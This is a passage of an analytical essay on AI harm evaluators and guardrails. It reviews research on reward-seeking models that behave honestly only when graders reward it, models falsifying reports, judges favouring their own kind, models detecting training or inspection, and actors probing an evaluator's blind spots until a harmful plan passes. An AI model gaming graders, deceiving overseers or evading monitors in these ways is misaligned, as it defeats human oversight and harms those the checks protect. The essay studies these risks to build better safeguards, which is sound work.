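A model that followed leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to depend on its belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

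All these models were actors, but an evaluator trained similarly could have the same fault. Suppose a company rewards its evaluator for verdicts that human reviewers approve of, and the reviewers rarely check scheduled jobs. An evaluator that has learned to satisfy them would estimate little harm from the temporary-folder patch, even if its network contains the information that a job empties the folder every Sunday. The experiment is also relevant to the actor, because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking actor would try to satisfy the harm evaluator as it would any other grader.

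The o3 results only indirectly support LawZero's decision to keep outcome rewards out of training, because they compare less reinforcement learning with more and include no model trained only to fit a fixed dataset. Such a model is also trained against a score. On old patches with known results, accurate answers score better, so a predictor that pursued the score would look the same as one that pursued accuracy. The two might differ on questions whose answers nobody will check, which the experiment doesn't test.

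The trend may not be general either. In a small course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, from another developer. Rewarding a model for fooling one grader apparently makes it attend more to graders in general, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

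### How an unrewarded trait can spread

LawZero's safety argument relies on training not directly favouring dangerous predictors. But a trait can become more common without being rewarded itself. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) replaced the language model with a simple table of actions and trained it with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, and the experimenters varied the correlation between quality and a separate trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

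The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, predicted the curves closely. Its selection term is

change in the average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness.

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task begin with a search for the grading script. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. Suppose also that training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success. The covariance between searching and success is 0.05 and the average success rate is 0.5, so the equation gives a rise of 0.1. In the next round, 60% of attempts will begin with the search, although nobody rewarded searching itself.

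Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 rounds of training all use the same kind of task, a trick specific to that task and the general habit of working out what the grader rewards both get 1,000 rounds of practice. If the rounds are split equally among ten kinds of task, each specific trick gets only 100, while the general habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare.

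This complicates training a broad harm evaluator by reinforcement learning. An evaluator that can judge patches, contracts and laboratory protocols needs varied training, and a general habit of pleasing graders earns the most reward when training is varied.

LawZero's design would avoid some of this pressure. In the toy experiment, a trait could spread only if some available action displayed it. Similarly, a predictor that starts from random weights and learns from records of who said what may begin with few of the strategic habits that a language model learns by imitation. The comparison is imperfect because the toy experiment used a table with a fixed set of actions, while a large network can acquire new behaviour during training.

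But hitchhiking does not depend on reinforcement learning. If predictors that model people's schemes well also tend to misreport some risks, selecting for a good fit to the data will also select for misreporting. In the theorem's terms, this need not raise C_bad, which compares predictors that fit about equally well. It would instead raise R_shell, because more of the predictors that fit well would be dangerous. The product of C_bad and R_shell could therefore be large even if training contains no signal about consequences.

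### Judges that favour their own kind

Developers already use language models as judges of other models' work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries above summaries that people considered equally good. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, this preference increased as recognition improved. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour other models that resemble them. The study measured resemblance partly by whether two models make the same mistakes, and found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

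A judge may favor output from related models because text like its own looks more plausible to it, so these results do not show loyalty. The reason matters little for a guardrail. Suppose an actor writes a harmful patch 10% of the time without noticing the harm, and the evaluator misses 10% of harmful patches. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of all patches are harmful and get through. If the evaluator misses the same harms as the actor, the full 10% get through and the evaluator blocks none of them.

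This counts against building an evaluator by giving the actor's own model a different prompt, which is common today. A model from another developer should do better, but this is less reliable as capable models become more similar. LawZero's predictor would use an unusual training method and data format, so it might share fewer of the actor's mistakes. It would still share mistakes caused by missing facts, such as the existence of an undocumented quarterly job.

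### What is easier about inspecting one number

To reproduce an agent's action, engineers may have to recreate the files, websites and messages it found along the way. LawZero's predictor would be stateless, meaning it would keep no memory between queries. So engineers could store a query with the version of the network that answered it, replay the query a year later, and then change one detail at a time.

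They would also have to store the random choices, because the predictor may average its estimate over several explanations sampled from the generator, and two runs can then give different numbers. If estimates based on single explanations have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average of 25 will still vary by about 2 points. An engineer who ignored this variation could mistake it for the effect of changing a word.

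Paired questions help find bias. The company could submit the same patch twice, once under the name of its own agent and once under a contractor's. If the estimate is 1% for the agent and 4% for the contractor, the author's identity affects it. That may be reasonable if contractors' patches have caused more trouble. The clearest pairs therefore change something that cannot affect the harm, such as the name of a variable that no other code uses.

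Probabilities also have to agree with one another. Suppose the evaluator gives a 30% probability that a scheduled job empties the temporary folder. It puts the probability of losing records at 80% if the job exists and 1% if it does not. The overall probability should then be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.247.

If the evaluator answers 2% when asked directly, at least one of the four answers is wrong, and engineers can tell this without knowing whether the job exists. They can rarely check an agent's decisions so simply.

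Consistency tests catch a false answer only when it conflicts with the evaluator's other answers, so they miss a mistaken belief that all the answers reflect. If the evaluator gave the job a probability of about 1.3%, the same calculation would yield 2% and all four answers would agree, but the records would still be lost on Sunday.

A single number also gives people less to read than an agent's record of its actions. The network that produces the number may perform billions of calculations, and a short answer doesn't make them clearer. LawZero wants written explanations to help, but language models increasingly reason without writing the reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and gives this as one reason his team now puts more effort into monitoring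 a model's internal activity directly.

A model can also reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes. Neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading in those episodes.

A stateless model can still recognise a test if the query gives it away. When Højmark and colleagues told models in the prompt about a conflict between grader and user, some identified the situation as a test and chose the user for that reason. An evaluator with no memory could likewise use dates or software versions to distinguish an old patch with a known result from a new one, and treat the two differently.

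### Looking inside

Researchers test inspection methods by planting a fault and asking other people to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

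A company that rents its evaluator from another firm is usually in the same position as the fourth team. A company that trains its own is better placed, particularly if it can search the training data. But even the successful teams had an advantage over real inspectors, because they knew there was something to find. An inspector who finds nothing in a deployed evaluator cannot tell whether the evaluator is sound or the search was too weak.

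Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either the grader, users or leadership. They then tried to recover each model's aim from its coding style. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three aims. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that this model had learned its aim poorly and that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. That may be right, but in a real audit nobody would know the model's true aim, so nobody could explain away a discrepancy in this way.

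Other auditors compare a fine-tuned network with the network it came from. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared them one neuron at a time. Neurons are small units that respond to some inputs and contribute to the model's output. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in open models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. The method also needs an earlier version that people trust, so it suits an evaluator adapted from a language model but not a predictor trained from random weights, which would have no earlier version.

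In late 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the usual view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. It estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if we count positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron they studied adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

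An inspector also needs to know how many neurons to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off all but the most active neurons for each token, which is a word or part of one. In the parts of the network they tested, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. That result came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed, allowing the same loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many.

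These findings make inspection more promising than it looked a year or two ago, but they do not yet let engineers explain a verdict. A harm evaluator has to be at least as capable as the actor, so it will probably be a large model with many active neurons per token. An engineer might find a neuron that responds to scheduled jobs, yet not know why it changed the estimate of harm so little. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so the reason for a bad estimate is unlikely to be in one place.

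Models may be able to detect when they are being inspected. Researchers at LawZero altered the internal activity of language models while they processed one sentence of a text. The researchers either blanked out some of the activity, as in dropout, a training technique, or added random noise. They then asked the models which sentence they had been processing when this happened. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from labelled examples to distinguish dropout from noise.

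Developers have used dropout in training and sometimes add noise in use, so LawZero raises the possibility that a model could tell from such signals whether it is in training. A predictor that answered honestly in training and dishonestly afterwards would need such a clue. The experiment shows only that models can report the difference when asked, and none of them used it to change its behaviour. The result is still a reason to build an evaluator without dropout, or to apply the same disturbance in training and in use, and to be careful with inspection methods that alter a network's activity.

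### What retraining changes

Suppose the company discovers the temporary-folder trick and trains its evaluator on 500 patches that use it. The retrained evaluator blocks all of them. It may have learned that moving records to a temporary folder can destroy them, or only that a certain folder name is bad. The difference appears when the actor proposes shortening an archive's expiry date, which also destroys records without a deletion in the patch.

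Experiments on language models suggest a serious risk that a model will learn only a narrow lesson from its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in one test raised scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

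Højmark and colleagues argue that some faults might survive any amount of such training. A reward-seeking model that behaves badly in a test may learn only that graders punish this behaviour in this setting. It then behaves well there and gets the highest score, so training has nothing further to correct. More varied tests do not help if the model correctly guesses what each grader rewards.

Training can also hide a fault in a network without removing it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had trained them to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, retraining might teach an evaluator to raise its answer for one kind of question without changing the reasoning behind its other answers.

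The separate evaluator still has some advantages. Engineers can retrain it without affecting the actor's ability to write code. They can run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 stored queries, list every verdict that changed, and read the ones they did not expect to change. If they retrained an agent instead, they would have to compare long sequences of actions that diverge after the first step.

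LawZero also argues that its predictor should learn broader lessons because it explains data through causes that apply in many situations. A record of one lost folder should then change its estimates wherever the same cause operates. This is plausible, but it can't be tested until the predictor is available. In the meantime, a company should judge each retrained evaluator on kinds of harm deliberately left out of the retraining data.

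### Patches that never run

Retraining the evaluator requires examples of its mistakes, but some of these are hard to find when it acts as a guardrail. Somebody may eventually notice the damage from a harmful patch it approved, but a harmless patch it blocked never runs, so nobody learns that the block was a mistake.

Suppose the actor submits 1,000 patches. The guardrail blocks 100 and approves 900, of which 9 lose needed records. If 60 of the blocked patches would have caused losses, the evaluator caught 60 of 69 harmful patches, or 87%, with 40 false alarms. If only 5 would have, it caught 5 of 14, or 36%, with 95 false alarms. The company's record of outcomes is the same in both cases because it only shows what happened with the approved patches.

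This affects the next version of the evaluator as well as the assessment of the current one. Only 1% of the patches that ran caused losses. A developer who treated these patches as typical could train an evaluator that rates almost everything safe, including the kinds of patch that the old version rightly blocked. The framework of Bengio and colleagues partly remedies this by including variables that record which facts entered the dataset, so the predictor can account for approved patches being an unrepresentative sample. It still has to guess what the blocked patches would have done.

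The company can test whether blocked patches are harmful by running some of them on a copy of the database. If 5 randomly chosen blocked patches all turn out harmless, the true rate of harm among blocked patches could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 59 harmless results in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. A copy also reveals only the harm that occurs inside it, so the test would miss later effects such as a customer disputing a bill fourteen months afterward.

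Even this is too dangerous for actions that might be catastrophic, so people have to rely on expert review and evidence from milder cases. Most false alarms among such actions will stay unknown. That may be acceptable, since a company can do without a few dangerous-looking experiments, but nobody can then measure how much useful work the guardrail prevents.

### When the next version learns from the last

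An evaluator that never learned from deployment would soon be out of date. But its verdicts help determine what happens in deployment, so learning from those results could bring back the feedback that consequence-invariant training removes.

Bengio and colleagues respond with their rule that outcomes may be used only as data for a later training run. Suppose the first version of the evaluator approved 40 deletions, and 12 of them lost needed records. The second version improves its score by accounting for those losses, and gets no credit for the number of losses being low.

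This deals with the direct route, but feedback can still have an influence when a company chooses which evaluator to keep, as it could when hospitals bought the predictor with the best record. Suppose the company tries one evaluator in spring and another in summer, and keeps the second because fewer customers complained. The second may be more accurate, or the harms it missed may take longer than a summer to be noticed.

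Choosing once among candidate evaluators exerts little selection pressure. If a trait occurs in a fraction f of candidate evaluators, the best of k independent candidates has it with probability at most k × f. Choosing among four can therefore make a dangerous trait at most four times as likely, whereas a training run adjusts the network repeatedly. The pressure accumulates if each new version starts from the weights of the last winner. After ten rounds of choosing among four, a particular sequence of inherited changes could be up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as without selection.

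Starting each version from random weights prevents most of this accumulation but requires repeating the training. It also keeps the new version closer to the conditions assumed by the safety theorem, whose estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are depends on the starting weights. Developers could still pass on the effects of selection by copying the winning version's settings and choice of data, which are harder to reset.

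A company could also compare versions only on cases from before it had any evaluator, since no evaluator's verdict can have influenced those outcomes. But each year those cases would look less like the patches the actor now writes.

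## Experiments on testing the evaluator apart from the actor

An evaluator only answers questions, so testers can ask it about ten thousand patches overnight. They can also ask it about situations too dangerous to stage, such as a command that opens the gates of a full dam.

The labels are harder to get. The company knows what its old patches did, but nobody has opened the dam, so an engineer has to predict what would happen. The test then measures whether the evaluator agrees with the engineer. If they share a mistaken belief about the dam, the evaluator gets a perfect score despite being wrong.

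### Does a forecast of 10% come true one time in ten?

A guardrail compares the evaluator's forecast probability of harm with a threshold, so its designers need to know whether the evaluator is calibrated. An evaluator is calibrated if harm occurs at the rates it forecasts, for example in about one in ten of the cases where it forecasts 10%. To check this, testers sort the forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the average forecast in each group against the share of cases in which harm occurred. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

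*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this gap for 13 classifiers that judge whether a text is harmful. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it ranged from about 9 percentage points, for the paper's own model, to 26. Bigger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. In the ShieldGemma family, the gap was 20 points for the smallest model, 12 for the middle one and 16 for the largest.

Llama Guard 4, another of the classifiers, does better than answering 50% every time under one scoring rule and much worse under another. Its average squared error is 0.127, compared with 0.25 for the constant answer, but its average logarithmic loss is 1.69, compared with 0.69. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit for a forecaster who is certain and wrong, so a small number of very confident mistakes probably explains the difference. If such a mistake makes a harmful case look safe, a stricter threshold hardly helps,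 because the estimate is far below any threshold that would let ordinary work continue.

Milder miscalibration is easier to fix. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use software tools, passes each raw risk score through an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled cases, a method called Platt scaling. This cut the calibration gap from 8.5 percentage points to 1.3. But the test had only 128 invented cases in 15 groups, or eight or nine per group on average, which is too few to reliably tell a 30% risk from a 50% one. Platt scaling also doesn't change the order of the scores, so if the evaluator rates the temporary-folder patch as safer than a harmless one, it will still do so afterwards.

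Testing an evaluator on rare harms takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful patches, testers need to run it on 299 harmful patches with no misses. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. A company that has lost records nine times has too few cases of its own, so it has to invent or borrow others, which may not resemble what its actor will propose.

### Misses and false alarms on agents' actions

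*CAPSafe* (2026) tests whether models can tell safe from unsafe actions by embodied agents, such as household robots. A Gemini model flagged 99.2% of the unsafe actions but accepted only 77.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, flagged 91.8% of the unsafe actions and accepted 93.4% of the safe ones, which gave it the highest overall accuracy.

The choice of evaluator depends on how common unsafe actions are and how much harm they could do. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions and 100 are unsafe. At these rates, the Gemini model would miss about one unsafe action and block about 2,250 safe ones, while Qwen would miss eight and block about 650. Seven more misses are probably acceptable in exchange for about 1,600 fewer blocked safe actions if the robot might drop a plate, but not if it might leave the gas on. Even then, people would soon switch off a guardrail that stopped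 the robot every four or five actions, as the Gemini model would.

Judging an action in isolation misses delayed harm, so some newer guardrails predict an action's consequences before judging it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break. The paper's guardrail uses a language model to predict the action's immediate effects, its possible later effects on the task, and which written rules those effects would violate. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and tries again.

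On labelled steps from recorded web tasks, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe steps. The best of the three guardrails without forecasting was right 89.5% of the time, so forecasting added about one percentage point. SafePred's accuracy and false alarm rate aren't enough to calculate how many unsafe steps it missed, because that also depends on how many steps were unsafe. It would have missed 29% of them if a fifth of the steps were unsafe, and 53% if a tenth were.

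The results on complete tasks look much better. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the actor, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99% on one benchmark and from 55% to 98% on another. The agent also finished more tasks. But the 55% comes from tests of attacks that take effect at once, which take little foresight to detect. On tasks with delayed risks, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%. If there were 44 of these tasks, which would fit the percentages, forecasting prevented three violations.

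Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the forecasts separately from their use. They gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and asked whether the next action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. Many models combined high accuracy with poor detection of the risky actions. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that calls everything safe is still 95% accurate. The problem was worst in household tasks when the model had only general safety advice, or rules drawn from other tasks, instead of the rules for the task at hand. A written description of harm seems to help models detect it, even when they presumably already know a good deal about household settings.

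Several models also detected far fewer risks beyond the next action. This could be a serious weakness in an evaluator that must foresee a billing dispute fourteen months away. However, the test was harder than a guardrail's job in one respect, because each question was about one specific later action and the model had to guess both what the actor would do and whether it would be safe. An evaluator that saw the actor's plan would have less to guess.

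### The same forecasts with a live actor

Zhao and colleagues then let four models act, each also serving as its own evaluator. When the guardrail blocked an action, the actor revised it and the guardrail checked the new version. A separate benchmark scored the results from 0 to 100. The scores on office-style digital tasks were as follows.

| Actor | Rule-following alone | With guardrail | Task completion alone | With guardrail |
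|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

With the guardrail, every actor broke fewer rules, but two of them also left more work unfinished. The guardrail was less useful in simulated household tasks. There, the share of runs that the benchmark confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three actors, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial.

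The guardrail also used about six times as many tokens per digital task as the actor alone. To avoid this overhead, *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the language model with a small network that keeps a running summary of risk. That might make it practical to check every action, though a network that small will hold little information about privacy law.

Advice without a veto was much less effective. When the actors could choose whether to ask for a forecast, they asked in 25% to 47% of the digital runs. They usually changed their next action after getting one, but at most a fifth of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In some cases an actor took a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead without further checks. An evaluator that misses a risk can therefore cause harm if the actor would have been more careful without the forecast.

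Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback to Qwen3.5-27B by keeping the guardrail's verdicts but replacing its explanations with unrelated text. Surprisingly, rule-following rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that the actor does not use the content of the forecasts faithfully. This matters less for a veto, which needs only the verdict. The explanations apparently helped the actor find another way to finish the task.

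They also reversed the verdicts, so that the guardrail blocked what it had classified as safe and allowed what it had classified as risky. Rule-following reached 90.1, higher than with the working guardrail, but task completion dropped to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. Judged by the safety score alone, the reversed guardrail would look better than the working one.

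### One evaluator for several actors

A company could test an evaluator once and then use it to guard every agent it buys. *OSGuard* (2026) partly tests this approach by running the same guardrail on stored single actions and during complete tasks. But actors propose different actions, so the same guardrail makes a different mix of mistakes with each.

*SafeHarbor* (2026) added the same guardrail to three agents. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 41% to 94% for an agent built on Qwen3-32B, from 69% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 80% to 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 18% for Qwen and from 3% to 6% for GPT-5, but fell from 19% to 15% for Claude. Someone who saw only the Qwen results would greatly overestimate how much the guardrail increased both kinds of refusal in the other two agents.

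Keeping the evaluator fixed when the actor changes is still convenient, because testers can attribute any change in results to the new actor. But they can't assume the evaluator's old miss rate applies to that actor.

### How well machines forecast public events

The evidence on forecasting in general is much better. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models and professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots scored −20 against ten professionals. Metaculus reports a score of −1.25 on 99 questions for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large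 as the summer one more than nine times in ten.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that sports or weather databases can answer some of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and argues that questions should come from people with decisions to make.

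Even allowing for that objection, it would now be hard to argue that machines cannot put sensible probabilities on open-ended events, though this was a reasonable doubt about harm evaluators two years ago.

Forecasting an agent's damage differs from answering a typical Metaculus question, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Tesla publishes the answer within weeks, the press has written about it at length, and earlier quarters are a good guide. Our company's evaluator has to account for a quarterly job that nobody documented, and its error may not come to light for fourteen months. It also has to make two forecasts, one if the patch runs and one if it doesn't, and only one can ever be checked against events.

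Some good forecasting habits may work badly in a harm evaluator. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly. That is sound advice for questions about stock market listings, but a patch is meant to change the status quo. An evaluator with the same habit might assume that a database that has survived so far will survive the patch too.

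A forecasting tournament with 99 questions also cannot test whether an evaluator can distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, as a guardrail for a busy agent may have to. More importantly, the actor determines which questions the evaluator has to answer, so it could exploit the evaluator's blind spots. A tournament does not test for this, because Tesla, for example, does not adjust its deliveries to fool a bot that is forecasting them.

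### Five hundred harmful plans

Suppose tests show that an evaluator misses 1% of harmful plans, and an actor keeps submitting harmful plans until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance rises from 9.6% for ten plans to 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred, even though the measured miss rate is accurate.

Errors are seldom independent, because variants of a plan tend to share whatever caused the evaluator's mistake. In the extreme case, the evaluator misses either every variant or none, so the chance that a harmful plan gets through stays at 1% no matter how many the actor tries. Partial correlation is more likely. For example, the evaluator might miss each harmful plan with probability 10% in one task out of ten and miss none in the other nine, which still gives an average miss rate of 1%.

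| Harmful plans tried | Independent errors | Errors confined to one task in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

Correlation therefore protects the company the first time an actor searches but exposes it afterwards, because an actor that remembers which kind of plan got through can use it again in every task with the same weakness. A 10% chance of getting a plan through in one task then becomes near certainty in a tenth of all tasks.

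A second evaluator helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would then miss one harmful plan in ten thousand, and five hundred attempts would succeed about 5% of the time. If the two share their blind spots, the company has paid twice for the same answer. (The worst-case rule of Bengio and colleagues would cover every plan at once, but only if the evaluator computes its posterior exactly.)

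Limiting the attempts takes less work. If a person takes over after three refusals, the chance falls to 3%, assuming independent errors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one good patch in 8,000 would set off three independent false alarms in a row. But revised versions of a good patch will often contain the same innocent feature that set off the first alarm, so people would be called in more often than this.

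Real search is also better aimed than the arithmetic assumes, because the actor learns something from each refusal about where to look next. An actor that deliberately tried to evade oversight would probably do even better, so a miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes would be a poor guide to its chances of getting past the evaluator.

### From choosing plans to training on the score

An actor can exploit an evaluator's errors without intending harm. Suppose it drafts a hundred patches, each with a true risk of 20%, and the evaluator's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The lowest of the hundred estimates will typically be about 2%. If the actor submits the patch with that estimate, perhaps because somebody told it to be careful, the guardrail will use a risk estimate of about 2% when the true risk is 20%.

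Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large model in place of the human judge and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

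When the language model simply wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the relative entropy between the selected answers and the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished by d = α/β. Larger imitations trained on more data gave a higher peak, but did not abolish the fall.

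Picking the best of n answers is a fairly gentle form of optimisation. It moves d to about 1.2 for ten answers and 2.9 for ten thousand, so generating a thousand times as many answers increases d less than two and a half times. Reinforcement learning can increase d further because it changes the model that writes the answers.

Those experiments are four years old and used small models by today's standards. The o3 results that Højmark and colleagues reported in July 2026 show that more reinforcement learning can also make a model attend more to what its grader rewards, which Gao and colleagues did not measure. The live runs by Zhao and colleagues tested a milder kind of pressure, since their actors revised blocked actions but did not train on the verdicts. A separate benchmark served as the original judge. On digital tasks, all four actors scored higher on that benchmark for following rules,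 so a few rounds of revision by actors that were not trying to cheat did not eliminate the guardrail's benefit.

### Should an agent care about the verdict at all?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against building agents whose goal is to have their plans rated highly. Suppose developers succeed in building an actor that wants high marks from a grader, and a grader that cares about making diamonds. In his view, the pair will still not make diamonds, because some of the enormous number of possible plans would get a high mark by mistake, and the actor is looking for the highest mark. An agent that valued diamonds itself might stumble on the same plans, but would have a reason to avoid them, since they produce no diamonds.

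Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that instilling values directly in an agent leaves the same selection pressure in a different place. Powerful agents are very selective about plans, and nearly all the alignment proposals that Shah thought might help use some process to make that selection reflect human information about what is good. That process can also go slightly wrong when people instil values directly. If developers once rewarded a plan that produced convincing pictures of diamonds, the agent may have learned to value pictures. It will then use all its ability to pursue pictures, without a separate grader that could reject its plans.

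Turner answered that values can be imperfect without disaster. If an agent's habit of adding diamonds to a plan whenever that is easy becomes weaker, the agent makes fewer diamonds in some situations, but nothing is searching for the flaw. Shah accepted this for a missing habit but not for a value that points at the wrong thing, because that value then drives the search. He added that a grader need not be perfect either, as long as the agent cannot find its errors.

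Another participant suggested that evaluation must be the harder route, since developers have to instil a goal and also make the evaluation match what they want. Shah was not persuaded, because two small gaps can be better than one large one. I lean towards Shah here, but only because the comparison needs measurements that nobody has made.

Turner's argument is strongest against a design in which a low harm estimate is itself the actor's goal. When the evaluator is used as a veto, the actor's goal is to finish its task, and it gains nothing by lowering the estimate further once it is under the threshold. It has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors only when the harmless ways to do the task are blocked, slow or hard to find. That will happen regularly, but the pressure is weaker than if the actor were always seeking the lowest estimate.

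If developers train the actor on the same verdicts, this difference disappears. A hundred refusals without explanations give the actor at most a hundred bits of information, which it may lose when the task ends. A training run can use millions of verdicts, and what the actor learns from them stays in its weights. The actor then proposes plans that pass from the start, so refusals become rare, and the company's records look the same whether the actor has learned to avoid harm or to avoid being caught by this evaluator.

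Companies could go from using the evaluator as a guardrail to using it as a training signal without deciding to. If they train the next actor only on successful runs, and a run succeeds only when the guardrail lets it through, the guardrail has become part of the reward. They can avoid some of this by keeping a second evaluator that never influences training and comparing the two. If the first evaluator's harm estimates fall while the second's don't change, the actor is probably learning the first evaluator's mistakes.

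Whether to explain refusals is a harder choice. In the tests on Qwen3.5-27B, genuine explanations raised task completion by about ten points compared with unrelated text. But they also show an actor searching for a way past the evaluator exactly which feature to change. It seems reasonable to explain refusals fully for routine patches, to give no explanation where missing a harmful patch would be catastrophic, and to accept that the dangerous work will go more slowly.

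### Whether the evaluator can keep up

Testing an evaluator on today's plans is also weak evidence of how well it will judge an actor that learns to make longer and stranger ones. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued about this in December 2022. In Alfour's scenario, a supervising AI and people working together can reliably judge plans up to a day ahead. The planning AI learns to avoid plans that look bad within that time. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that goes wrong much later, and the supervisors approve it.

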